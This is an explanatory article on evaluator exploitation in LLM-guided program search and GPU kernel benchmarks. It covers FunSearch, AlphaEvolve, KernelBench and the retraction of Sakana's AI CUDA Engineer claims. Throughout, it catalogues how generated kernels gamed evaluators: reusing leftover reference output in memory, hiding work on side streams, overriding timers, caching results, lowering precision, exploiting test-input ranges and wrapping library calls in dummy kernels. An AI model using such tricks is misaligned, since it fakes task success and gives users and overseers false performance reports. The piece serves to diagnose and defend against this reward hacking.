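# Evaluator exploitation in LLM-guided discovery of algorithms, programs and GPU kernels

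## How does an LLM search for programs, and what does the evaluator check?

In LLM-guided program search, a large language model (LLM) proposes a program, and an evaluator made of ordinary code runs and scores it. The best-scoring programs go back into the model's prompt as material for the next proposals. Researchers have used this method to find mathematical objects, scheduling rules and fast code for graphics processors. It suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, because a computer can run and rank a million attempts even if nobody knows how to write a better program.

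Selection uses no information about what the users want except the ranking, so a flaw in the evaluator can provide another route to a high score. Evaluator exploitation means raising the score through such a flaw or gap instead of by performing the task better, whether or not this was intended. It is a form of reward hacking, the broader term for a system raising its measured reward in ways its designers did not want.

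### One turn of the loop

The method descends from genetic programming, which changes and recombines code at random and keeps whatever scores well. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer method as the same evolutionary algorithm with a language model supplying the changes.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch is the easiest system to follow. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced it for problems such as the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero in every position, counting modulo 3 (so that 1 + 2 = 0). The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given *n*, and mathematicians know its exact size only up to *n* = 6.

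The user writes an `evaluate` function, which here returns the size of the set, and a skeleton program. The skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the list with the highest priority that does not break the rule. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. One turn goes like this:

1. Sample. The system picks one of several separate populations, called islands, and draws two earlier programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
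2. Prompt. It sorts the two by score, labels them `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, and adds the bare first line of a `priority_v2`. The model fills in the rest.
3. Run. An evaluator executes the new function inside the skeleton on chosen inputs, such as several values of *n*. It discards the program if it runs too long, uses too much memory or returns something invalid.
4. Score. The evaluator combines the results on the different inputs, for instance by taking their mean.
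5. Store. The program joins the island that its parents came from.
6. Select. Every four hours the system empties the half of the islands with the weakest best programs, and restarts each of them from a copy of the top program on a surviving island.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically ran 15 copies of the sampling step and 150 evaluators in parallel, and drew about a million programs in all. In eight dimensions, only four of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 lists, which was larger than any known before.

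The sampling rule shows how much depends on the number that the evaluator returns. FunSearch groups the programs on an island by their scores and draws group *i* with probability

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the group's score and T, the temperature, sets how strongly the draw favours the top. With T = 1, a group that leads another by 2 points comes up about 7 times as often, and one that leads by 10 points about 22,000 times as often. A program with a falsely high score would therefore soon supply most of the prompts on its island, and at the next reset copies of it could seed other islands. The loop amplifies an evaluator's mistakes exactly as it amplifies good ideas.

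Cap sets leave little room for that. The model cannot edit the skeleton, and the skeleton never adds a list that would break the rule, so even the worst priority function yields a small but valid cap set. FunSearch's other main problem, online bin packing, has a weaker guarantee. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and the program must choose a bin for each, using as few bins as possible. Because the score is an average over one sample of cases, even a correct bin count doesn't show how the program would do on a different mix of items. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the finished rules on benchmark sets from outside the search, where the new rules beat the two standard ones, first fit and best fit.

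### From one function to whole files

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, lets the model change much more code. The user marks blocks of code in an existing project, and the model returns edits that each give a passage to find and its replacement. The user still writes the `evaluate` function. In a search for large graphs with some property, for example, the function runs the evolved code to get a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, built the system for open scientific problems whose answers a machine can grade, and for three parts of Google's own computing: data-centre scheduling, chip circuits and the code that trains its Gemini models. The system improved several records on mathematical problems. The paper compares it with FunSearch roughly as follows.

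| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model edits | one Python function, 10 to 20 lines | whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time for one evaluation | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Programs sampled | millions | thousands |
| What the prompt holds | earlier programs | earlier programs, instructions, literature, test results |
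| Scores | one | several at once |

Because a single evaluation can take a lot of compute, AlphaEvolve can run it as a cascade, in which a candidate moves on to harder tests only after doing well on easier ones. A separate model can also grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity.

Evaluation can filter out only the incorrect suggestions that the evaluator can detect, although Novikov and colleagues write that it allows AlphaEvolve to "avoid any incorrect suggestions from the base LLM". They were more careful in practice. When AlphaEvolve rewrote code for attention, the central operation of modern language models, they compared each version with the original on random inputs during the search. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

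Open-source versions of this design followed, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius has announced AlphaEvolve's general release to the company's cloud customers. In the system of Peng and colleagues, an agent stays on each island for the whole search and runs its own experiments before it submits a candidate. All of these systems still need an evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's evaluator typically comes from the user. A well-engineered search may therefore be optimising against a hastily written checker.

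### GPU kernels and KernelBench

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many small calculations at once. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one computation on it, such as a matrix multiplication. NVIDIA, whose chips run most of the kernels in this literature, defines a kernel as a function that runs N times in parallel, once in each of N threads. For example, to add two lists of a million numbers, a kernel can start a million threads that each add one pair.

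Neural networks consist largely of such operations, so faster kernels save money and electricity. But writing them takes even experts a long time. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, came out five years before FlashAttention, a much faster kernel for its central step. Most researchers never write kernels and instead use PyTorch, a Python library that calls ready-made ones.

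*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 250 kernel-writing tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete network architectures. Each task supplies a reference implementation, which is a trusted PyTorch program, and the model must write a faster replacement that produces matching output. KernelBench does not search for programs itself, but it gives each candidate a numerical score without human help, so a search can use it as an evaluator. Several projects have built on it, including Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer.

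The original protocol checks correctness first. It generates five sets of random numbers, always in the same array sizes, runs both programs on them and compares the outputs. The outputs don't have to match exactly, because computers round numbers and adding them in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The *KernelBench* announcement from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the permitted difference as 0.01, both absolute and relative, and calls this generous because it leaves room for lower-precision arithmetic and different algorithms.

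Timing comes next. After three warm-up runs the evaluator times each program 100 times and takes the mean. The speedup is the reference's time divided by the candidate's, so a candidate that needs 1 millisecond where PyTorch needs 2 has a speedup of 2x. To rank models over all N tasks, Ouyang and colleagues use

fast_p = (1/N) × (number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p)

so that fast_1 is the share of tasks on which a model's kernel is both correct and faster than PyTorch.

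Ouyang and colleagues test each kernel on five random inputs. They rely on random testing because no procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave identically on every input. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. To see whether more tests would help, they compared the results of five tests with those of a hundred on 100 generated kernels. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others. Fifty passed every test, 19 gave wrong values on every test, and the remaining 31 did not compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape.

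This is good evidence that five inputs catch ordinary bugs, but much weaker evidence that they are enough for a search, which keeps any program that passes. A hundred inputs of the same kind can miss the same bugs as five. For example, a kernel that works only for positive numbers will pass any number of tests with positive inputs.

### Soundness, and four ways a score can mislead

The verifier is the part of the evaluator that accepts or rejects a candidate program as correct. It is sound if it never accepts a program that fails to do the task. Accepting such a program is called a false acceptance. KernelBench's verifier is not sound, and no verifier that tests only a handful of inputs can be sound for programs in general.

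Rejecting a correct program loses the search one candidate, but accepting an incorrect one can ruin the whole run, because the incorrect program stays in the population and wins if its score is high enough. Even an evaluator flaw that only one proposal in 100,000 happens to hit will turn up about ten times in a search of a million programs.

Soundness also covers only part of the evaluator. A perfect verifier does nothing for a broken timer or an unfair comparison. Altogether a score can mislead in four ways:

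- **The evaluator accepts a wrong output.** Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, lists kernels that compute nothing at all. They pass because the evaluator reads their answer from the same memory in which the reference implementation has left the right one.
- **The evaluator mismeasures the time.** In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a project that trained a model to write kernels, 82 of 250 generated programs did their work in a second queue on the GPU while KernelBench's timer watched only the main one. The result was a false overall speedup of 18x.
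- **The program is right only on the tested cases.** Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, asked the model GPT-5.5 for a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Since no test input was negative, a kernel that returned its input unchanged passed, with a reported speedup of 374x.
- **The task or the baseline is so weak that a correct program means little.** Zhang and colleagues also found three tasks whose output is zero whatever the input. And the standard PyTorch baseline ran without TF32, a faster mode for matrix multiplication that one line of code switches on, so a kernel that merely used this mode looked like a large advance.

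Accepting a program that produces wrong outputs or fails outside the tests is a false acceptance, and the reported result is false. With a faulty timer, the program may be correct but its measured speed is wrong. With a weak baseline, the program works and the timing is accurate, but the result is still overrated, and improving the verifier will not reveal this.

Whether a program counts as "right only on the tested cases" depends on the specification. KernelBench deliberately allows a kernel to work for only one array size, since engineers often specialise kernels this way for speed. Zhang and colleagues also allow this, and object only to kernels that depend on the particular values in the array. A user who needed a general-purpose kernel would also reject one that works for only one size.

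Evaluator exploitation is older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolved programs, robots and simulated creatures. In one account, the program-repair system GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which it and all its rivals got perfect scores. A search for ways to brake landing aircraft found forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed to zero, which was scored as a perfectly gentle stop. Lehman and colleagues chose the accounts from 90 submissions for their interest, so the collection shows that exploitation happens in many kinds of search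 but can't be used to estimate how often.

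## What went wrong with the AI CUDA Engineer's speedup claims?

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its chips. Sakana claimed speedups of 10x to 100x over PyTorch. Within a day, outside users re-ran some of the kernels and found that one of the most impressive was slower than PyTorch. Sakana then admitted that its evaluator had accepted kernels without properly checking them.

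### The pipeline and its claims

Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe four stages in *The AI CUDA Engineer*. First, a language model rewrites a PyTorch program so that everything it depends on, such as a network's weights, is an explicit input. Second, a model translates the result into a CUDA kernel. If the kernel doesn't compile or its output doesn't match PyTorch's, the model gets a summary of the error and tries again. Third, the system runs an evolutionary search for faster kernels. In each round, it shows several models up to five working kernels, slowest first, and collects four new proposals, so ten rounds give 40 kernels per task. Fourth, it stores successful kernels in an "innovation archive" and uses the ones from similar tasks as examples in later prompts. Each kernel cost about $15 in model fees and took less than two hours.

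The AI CUDA Engineer worked on the 250 tasks in KernelBench. Sakana's announcement, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 401* (2025), claimed kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch for common operations. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) also reports a claim of up to fivefold gains over existing CUDA kernels. Lange and colleagues' project page gave even higher figures for two operations, 381x for instance normalisation and 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

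Typical speedups were much smaller. Sakana's kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those 186 and 1.34x over all 250. Sakana also released an archive of 30,615 kernels. It described the 17,481 that had passed the correctness check as "verified", which could mean only that its own evaluator had accepted them.

The announcement's 10x to 100x speedups came from the top of the distribution, where a search that ranks kernels by speed will collect its false results. A few absurd values barely change a median, so the median speedups could be roughly right even if the headline figures were badly wrong.

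### The first day

Sakana had published the kernels, so anyone with a suitable GPU could test them. The next day, TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025) reported that one user had measured a 3x slowdown. Sakana had claimed a speedup of about 150x for that kernel, probably the one for lower triangular matrices, so the claim was off by a factor of roughly 450. In a later version of their report, Lange and colleagues give about 4.5x as the best result for that task in their comparison of search settings.

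Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, blamed a subtle bug in the code. He also said that getting "wildly different results" from two benchmark runs should have made Sakana stop and think.

Sakana conceded on the same day, Friday 21 February. In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), it thanked a user called @main_horse for testing the kernels. It said the system had found a "memory exploit" that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, said it had made the evaluator more robust, and promised a revised paper. The amended report changed "a number of cases" to "a small percentage of cases", but neither text gives a count.

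It seems Sakana could have caught the flaw earlier. Scrapbox quotes a commenter who defended the company, arguing that the flaw was an unexpected side effect that could only come to light afterwards. But Sakana had the conflicting benchmark runs that Beyer mentioned, and according to Halfacree it had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run. It therefore knew of this kind of failure before the announcement, and evidently had not removed every way for it to happen. Lange and colleagues also write that they checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial or exploitative code.

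Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later gave a much lower estimate. He said preliminary results put the gains closer to 10% to 100% (speedups of 1.1x to 2x), according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarizes a Nikkei Asia report.

### How a kernel can pass without computing anything

The memory flaw comes from the ordinary way PyTorch reuses GPU memory. When a program frees an array, PyTorch keeps the block of memory and uses it for the next array of that size, without clearing it first because clearing takes time. A kernel's code can also allocate an "empty" array, whose contents are unspecified. This is normal practice, since a working kernel overwrites every number in the array.

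Suppose the task is to double four numbers, and the test input is 3, 1, 4, 2.

1. The reference implementation runs and writes 6, 2, 8, 4 into a block of GPU memory.
2. The evaluator copies this answer elsewhere for the later comparison and frees the block. The four numbers are still in it.
3. The candidate kernel asks for an empty array of four numbers, and PyTorch hands it the same block.
4. The candidate returns the array without writing anything to it.
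5. The evaluator compares 6, 2, 8, 4 with its copy and accepts the kernel. It then times a program that does no work, and reports an enormous speedup.

Testing more inputs does not help, because the reference runs first each time and leaves its output in the block. If the next input is 5, 0, 7, 1, the reference leaves 10, 0, 14, 2 there.

A kernel that does only part of the work can also pass. If it computes the first two numbers and skips the rest, the leftover values fill in the remainder. An ordinary programming mistake, such as starting too few threads, can produce such a kernel. Beyer's explanation (a bug) and Sakana's (an exploit) are therefore compatible, because a bug in the kernel can leave part of the output unwritten, and a bug in the evaluator then makes the output look right.

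In any other program, the same kernel would return whatever numbers happened to be in memory, so its approval was a false acceptance. The evaluator could have caught the error by running the candidate before the reference or by overwriting the freed block with junk values.

### The revised paper

The promised revision appeared in September 2025 with a new title and emphasis. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an updated system with newer language models on 200 KernelBench tasks, leaving out the 50 complete network architectures. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

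These averages come from a new run, so they can't be compared directly with February's medians, but they show how much a minority of tasks can raise an average. The list of compromised tasks contains 19 single operations and 69 short sequences of operations. If both figures are plain averages over tasks, the 88 excluded tasks must have averaged a speedup of about 5.2x.

Lange and colleagues based their criteria on earlier filtering by the evaluation organisation METR. They excluded a task if any of the following held:

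- All its outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01. That is within KernelBench's original tolerance, so a kernel that always returned zero could pass.
- The outputs varied too little between random seeds, with a standard deviation below 0.01.
- The outputs were nearly uniform along some dimension of the array.
- Changing the input changed the output by less than 0.01.
- The language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the reference implementation to be inefficient, or to contain steps that made no difference to the result.

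The last criterion is the only one that applies to about 60 of the 88 tasks, and it is also the most debatable. One of the excluded tasks multiplies matrices, adds a term and applies ReLU, as an ordinary neural network layer does. A kernel that merges those steps could give a real and useful speedup. So while some of the drop from 3.13x to 1.49x comes from removing false or meaningless speedups, some may come from removing legitimate optimisations that failed a strict filter.

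The list is still damaging for the February results. In its tables of highlights, the amended version of the first report features eight tasks from the two groups that Sakana later filtered:

| Task | Speedup over PyTorch in the first report | On Sakana's later list of compromised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3D convolution, group normalisation, mean | 84.67x | yes |
| 3D transposed convolution, mean, addition, softmax, tanh | 84.01x | yes |
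| Product with a diagonal matrix | 56.76x | yes |
| Matrix product, sum, max, average, log-sum-exp | 21.08x | yes |
| Layer normalisation | 7.84x | no |
| Matrix product, dropout, mean, softmax | 7.21x | yes |
| Cosine similarity loss | 7.0x | yes |
| Cross-entropy loss | 5.16x | no |

Every speedup above 8x is on a task that Sakana later rejected. The task in the top row, for example, applies group normalisation, which shifts each group of numbers so that its average is zero, and then takes the average. With the standard settings the answer is zero, apart from rounding errors, whatever the convolution produced. Lange and colleagues report that one model reached 112x on this task in the translation stage, before the search for speed began.

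The September paper also introduced a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values and covers the backward pass, which is needed for training. The system uses language models to screen out bad kernels before the GPU tests. On twelve robust-kbench tasks, Lange and colleagues report speedups of up to 2.5x on the forward pass and smaller gains on the backward pass. When they timed some kernels on input sizes that the search had not used, the kernels for layer normalisation and for a small linear layer with ReLU lost performance, while a kernel for a block of the image network ResNet kept its advantage.

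Sakana has removed the 10x to 100x claim from the web page of its original announcement, which now shows only the abstract of the September paper. But in November 2025 the project page still advertised the 381x and 147x speedups and described the archive as verified.

### Two "cheating" kernels that give the right answer

Lange and colleagues print the code of two kernels from the September run as examples of cheating. The kernels, with speedups of 51x and 124x, are for tasks in the table above. Both compute what their task literally asks for, without using the memory flaw.

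The 51x kernel multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal, so the product just scales each row of the other matrix. For example, with 2 and 3 on the diagonal:

diag(2, 3) × [[1, 4], [5, 6]] = [[2, 8], [15, 18]]

The first row doubles and the second triples. The PyTorch reference instead builds the full matrix, zeros included, and does a general matrix multiplication. For a diagonal of length N and a second matrix with M columns, that takes N²M multiplications, though only NM are needed. The kernel does only those NM multiplications, and its result is correct for any diagonal and any second matrix.

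Lange and colleagues attribute the speedup to a reference implementation that does not use efficient broadcasting, PyTorch's built-in way of applying one value across a whole row. A programmer could get the same saving by changing one line of the PyTorch code. The speedup is real, but it is measured against a weak baseline, so it is a poor measure of the system's skill at writing kernels.

The 124x kernel depends on a quirk of the task. The reference performs a 3D transposed convolution, an expensive operation that image models use, averages the result over all channels, adds a constant and applies softmax across the channels. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

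softmax(x)_i = exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

After the averaging, only one channel is left, so each number's share is exp(x)/exp(x) = 1, whatever x is. The last steps are tanh, which squeezes numbers into the range between −1 and 1, and multiplication by a scaling factor. Every number in the output is therefore tanh(1), about 0.76, times that factor, regardless of the input.

The kernel writes the constant 1.0, with a comment in its code that softmax over a single value is always 1.0. The code still contains the loops for the whole convolution, but nothing uses their result. The compiler presumably deletes them, which would explain why a kernel with so much code runs so fast.

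A kernel that relies on leftover memory stops working as soon as someone uses it elsewhere, and a better verifier would reject it. That verifier would still accept these two kernels, because they would go on giving the right answers. To remove their misleading speedups, the benchmark's designers would have to change the reference in one case and the task in the other.

Calling both kernels cheating also hides a difference in usefulness. Someone whose program multiplies by diagonal matrices the slow way would benefit from the 51x kernel. It's hard to imagine anyone needing the 124x kernel, because no sensible network computes a convolution and then discards the result.

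### NVIDIA's audit of the archive

A year after the announcement, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA compared part of Sakana's archive with their own system in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*. They chose 59 KernelBench problems, mostly operations that matter for current language models. For each problem, they took the fastest kernel that the archive marked as correct and had a language model review its code. If the model flagged the kernel for gaming the benchmark or only calling ready-made PyTorch functions, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

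| Outcome | Problems |
| --- | --- |
| Accepted, no issues | 28 |
| Accepted, minor issues | 24 |
| No acceptable kernel: PyTorch functions only | 3 |
| No acceptable kernel: gaming | 2 |
| No correct kernel in the archive | 2 |

Minor issues are flaws that probably don't affect the speed, such as a kernel working only if its input is contiguous in memory.

For 52 of the 59 problems, the archive held a kernel that the reviewer considered legitimate, though it was often not the fastest one. The reviewer went through 450 kernels to find those 52, which implies 398 rejections. This rejection rate doesn't show that nearly 90% of the archive is bogus. The archive has about 70 supposedly correct kernels per task, and the reviewer rejected all of them for five problems, so those five alone could account for some 350 of the rejections. The audit also started with the fastest kernels, where gaming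 is most likely. And a kernel that only calls PyTorch functions may well give correct results, although it isn't the custom code that the benchmark asks for.

The accepted kernels had an average speedup of 1.13x over PyTorch, calculated as a geometric mean so that a few huge values count for less. Hari and colleagues relied on Sakana's own timings and a language model's reading of the code, without rerunning the kernels. They were also comparing a rival's system with their own. Even so, 1.13x is within the range that Ha gave after the retraction, near its lower end.

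## How can a GPU kernel score well without doing the work?

Using leftover memory is one of many ways a kernel can get an unearned speedup. Each relies on an assumption built into the evaluator, for example, that the timer covers all the work or that an output close to the reference's came from the intended computation.

The most detailed count comes from NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi et al., 2026), which drew 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models and ran language-model agents on them to find fast solutions. It checked each submission while it ran and used an LLM judge, a language model that reads the submitted code and classifies it as legitimate or not. It rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, which implies a total of about 4,060.

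| Exploit | Rejected submissions | Share of all submissions | Assumption that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing in lower precision than the task asked for | 259 | 6.4% | A close enough output came from arithmetic in the requested format |
| Altering timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | The evaluator's own code stays as written |
| Hiding work on another stream | 100 | 2.5% | All the work goes through the queue that the timer covers |
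| Reusing a cached output | 67 | 1.6% | Every timed run computes its result again |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% | Various |

The last row is the remainder, assuming each submission is counted only once. It includes submissions that hid work in background threads and submissions that stopped computing after passing the first correctness check.

These figures include only what the checks caught, and they omit some well-known exploits. The table has no row for kernels that depend on the range of the test inputs. It also omits calls to ready-made library routines, which Lin and colleagues allowed because they had their agents work in PyTorch.

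The rate was lower in live competitions. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, found exploits in 3.45% of 141,800 submissions to three contests for AMD chips, before they installed a new defence. People as well as agents took part, and the evaluation code was public. Different rules may explain part of the gap, since reduced precision accounts for 44% of NVIDIA's rejections, and without it NVIDIA's rate would be about 8%.

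### Wrong outputs that pass the check

Numbers in the standard FP32 format use 32 bits and carry about seven significant digits. FP16 uses 16 bits and carries about three, which halves the memory traffic and lets the chip use faster arithmetic units. A kernel can convert its inputs to FP16, compute in that format and convert the result back. The output then has the requested type, and only its rounding error shows that the kernel used lower precision.

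FP16 can't store 2,049, for example, and rounds it to 2,048, an error of 0.05%, which is well within KernelBench's original tolerance of 1%. The evaluator can't distinguish such an error from a legitimate kernel's rounding differences using the output alone.

Other kernels depend on which numbers the evaluator happens to test. The clearest case is the kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for Zhang and colleagues, which returned its input instead of applying ReLU. The test input was an array of about 1.6 billion random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The kernel passed without moving any data or doing any arithmetic, hence the reported speedup of 374x. Zhang and colleagues then tested kernels on altered versions of the standard inputs. With three numbers in place of 1.6 billion, the results look like this:

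| Input | Correct output | Kernel's output | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard: 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | pass |
| Three times as large: 0.6, 2.1, 2.7 | 0.6, 2.1, 2.7 | 0.6, 2.1, 2.7 | pass |
| A hundredth as large: 0.002, 0.007, 0.009 | 0.002, 0.007, 0.009 | 0.002, 0.007, 0.009 | pass |
| Negated: −0.2, −0.7, −0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.2, −0.7, −0.9 | fail |

Only the negated inputs expose the kernel. A test with arrays of another size would have missed the shortcut, because the code used it only at the benchmark's exact array size and otherwise ran a proper ReLU kernel. The negative inputs also have to be large enough in magnitude for the error to exceed the test's tolerance. If the kernel returns −0.002 where the answer is 0, it still passes a test with a tolerance of 0.01.

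A tolerance can even be larger than the correct values, so that a kernel can pass by outputting only zeros. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) found that an output of all zeros passes four of 60 KernelBench tasks at the tolerance for 16-bit formats and two at the stricter FP32 tolerance. One of the four tasks applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. Each output row must add up to 1, so a typical entry is about 0.0000025, while the 16-bit tolerance is 0.01.

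Two wrong softmax kernels got through this gap. The first wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283x, a speed that Agarwal and colleagues recognised as physically impossible. The second applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored a believable 1.74x, and for two days they thought it was their best result. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a similar kernel that scored 104x while accidentally reading uninitialised memory.

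Errors can also cancel out when a task reduces a large array to one number. In a task that Zhang and colleagues describe, the program compares a table of about a billion predictions with a list of targets and returns the average loss. A kernel written by the model Kimi K2.6 matched the targets to the table's rows instead of its columns. Every target is either −1 or 1, so the kernel used the wrong value about half the time. But the predictions and targets were both random, so the average hardly changed. The kernel passed on all four kinds of input, with a speedup of 8.3x.

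Evaluation also relies on the candidate not changing its inputs. A program that overwrites them can change what a later run has to compute. The evaluator in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of agents that write kernels, rejects such programs before compiling them.

### Work that the timer misses

Evaluators often time a program by running it repeatedly on the same input. The program can compute the answer once, store it, and return the stored copy on later runs. Every output is correct, but the average time mostly measures how long it takes to look up the stored answer.

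Some programs in *CUDA-L1* saved their answers and looked them up by the input's address in memory. If the evaluator put new numbers at the same address, the program returned the answer for the old ones. This should fail the correctness check, but in a few cases the old and new answers were close enough to pass.

Other exploits work because a program on the CPU puts GPU operations in a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for them to finish. KernelBench's original timer puts one marker in the main stream before the candidate's operations and another after them, and reports the time between the two.

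Suppose a candidate puts 5 milliseconds of work in a second stream. The main stream then holds little besides the timing markers, and the timer may report 0.02 milliseconds. By the time the evaluator compares the outputs, the GPU has finished the work and the answer is correct. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a timer measures little more than the time taken to launch the work.

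The frequency of this trick varies widely between settings. It appeared in about a third of the programs generated in *CUDA-L1*, where training rewarded it until the researchers noticed. The share was 2.5% in SOL-ExecBench, which checks for it.

Lin and colleagues describe a more intricate case involving a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU operations that a program can replay with little overhead. One agent's recording missed the main kernel because the kernel ran on a different stream. The kernel ran once during recording and left the correct answer in the output memory. The timed replays did nothing, but the output memory still held that answer.

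A program can also postpone the work until the timer has stopped. It returns a placeholder that looks like an array but holds only the inputs and instructions for the calculation. The timer stops when the function returns, so it measures only how long it takes to create the placeholder. Comparing the output with the reference then triggers the calculation, and the result is correct. Outside users spotted this exploit and reported it to the *CUDA-L1* project on GitHub.

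A cruder exploit is to alter the timing functions. If an evaluator loads the candidate into the same Python process as its own code, the candidate can replace functions the evaluator relies on, including those that measure time. The reported time then doesn't depend on the kernel's actual speed, so a correct but slow kernel can score well. This was the second most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench.

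### Programs that skip the assignment

KernelBench asks for a custom kernel, but an evaluator can measure a program's output and running time correctly and still give credit to a program that has none. These measurements don't show whether the computation ran in a custom kernel or in PyTorch. A program that calls PyTorch's own routine gives the right answer at about PyTorch's speed.

This brings no large speedup, but it can still pay. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPUs. An incorrect kernel earned a reward of 0, and a correct one earned

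reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(speedup − 0.8)))

A correct program that only matches the baseline's speed gets a reward of 0.55, and one that is twice as fast gets 0.77. Without further checks, a program that calls a library routine as fast as the baseline would therefore get more than two-thirds of the reward for a 2x kernel, with almost no risk of getting 0.

Tehrani and colleagues found six versions of this exploit:

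- The program calls the library routine and has no kernel of its own.
- It defines a kernel but never calls it.
- It calls the kernel only under a condition that never holds.
- It runs the kernel and throws the result away.
- It runs a kernel that adds zero or multiplies by one.
- It gets the answer from the library and runs a kernel that copies it.

Searching the code for a kernel catches only the first version. Checking whether a kernel runs catches the first three, and also checking whether the program uses the kernel's output catches the fourth. Catching the last two requires examining what the kernel computes.

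*Kevin* (2025), another project that trained models to write CUDA kernels, found the same behaviour in early experiments with a small model. Some of the model's programs ran their own kernel and fell back on the PyTorch reference if it failed. The paper suggests that this happens when a task is too hard for the model, because if every attempt to write a working kernel fails, only the programs that call the reference earn a reward, and training reinforces them.

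On tasks that chain several operations, a stronger model avoided the work more subtly, by writing kernels for the fast steps, such as ReLU, and leaving the slow convolution to PyTorch. If the convolution takes 90% of the running time, even removing all the other steps gives a speedup of only 1.11x.

*Dr. Kernel* (2026) uses the term "lazy optimization" for correct but trivial kernels that bring no meaningful speedup, and distinguishes this from reward hacking. Programs in *CUDA-L1* went further and shrank the task itself by lowering settings such as the batch size (the number of examples processed at once).

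### The border with legitimate optimisation

Fast kernels usually rely on assumptions about their input. Zhang and colleagues describe a GPT-5.5 kernel for a chain of six operations, written for exactly 64 channels. Because that number is fixed, the compiler can write out all 64 steps in advance and keep the intermediate values in the chip's fastest memory. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

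Both LLM judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues called one kernel a hack because it would ignore any channels beyond 64 and return a wrong answer. The researchers accept kernels written for one array size, so they overruled the judges. They also accepted a kernel that adds up only 128 terms, the number in the test, although the reference code's default is 512.

This is fair for a benchmark that gives the model the array sizes. But neither kernel raises a warning on a larger array, so anyone who reuses one has to add a size check. The ReLU kernel had such a check and handled other sizes correctly, but it was an exploit because of its assumption about the values.

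Li, Khudia and Jin of Databricks write specialised kernels on purpose in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*. They warn that a miraculous speed often comes from a measurement bug or from a kernel that looks good only under a "hidden assumption". Stating the assumption solves much of the problem. An engineer can then decide whether a kernel written for 64 channels fits a given model. If a ReLU kernel stated that its inputs must not be negative, the engineer would see that it was useless.

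A harder case is GPT-5.5's kernel for the cumulative product, in which each output is the product of all the inputs so far. For example, the inputs 0.5, 0 and 3 give 0.5, 0 and 0. The kernel stopped once the running product reached exactly zero and left zeros in the rest of the row, which gave a 4.3x speedup. Both LLM judges called this a hack, and Zhang and colleagues agreed.

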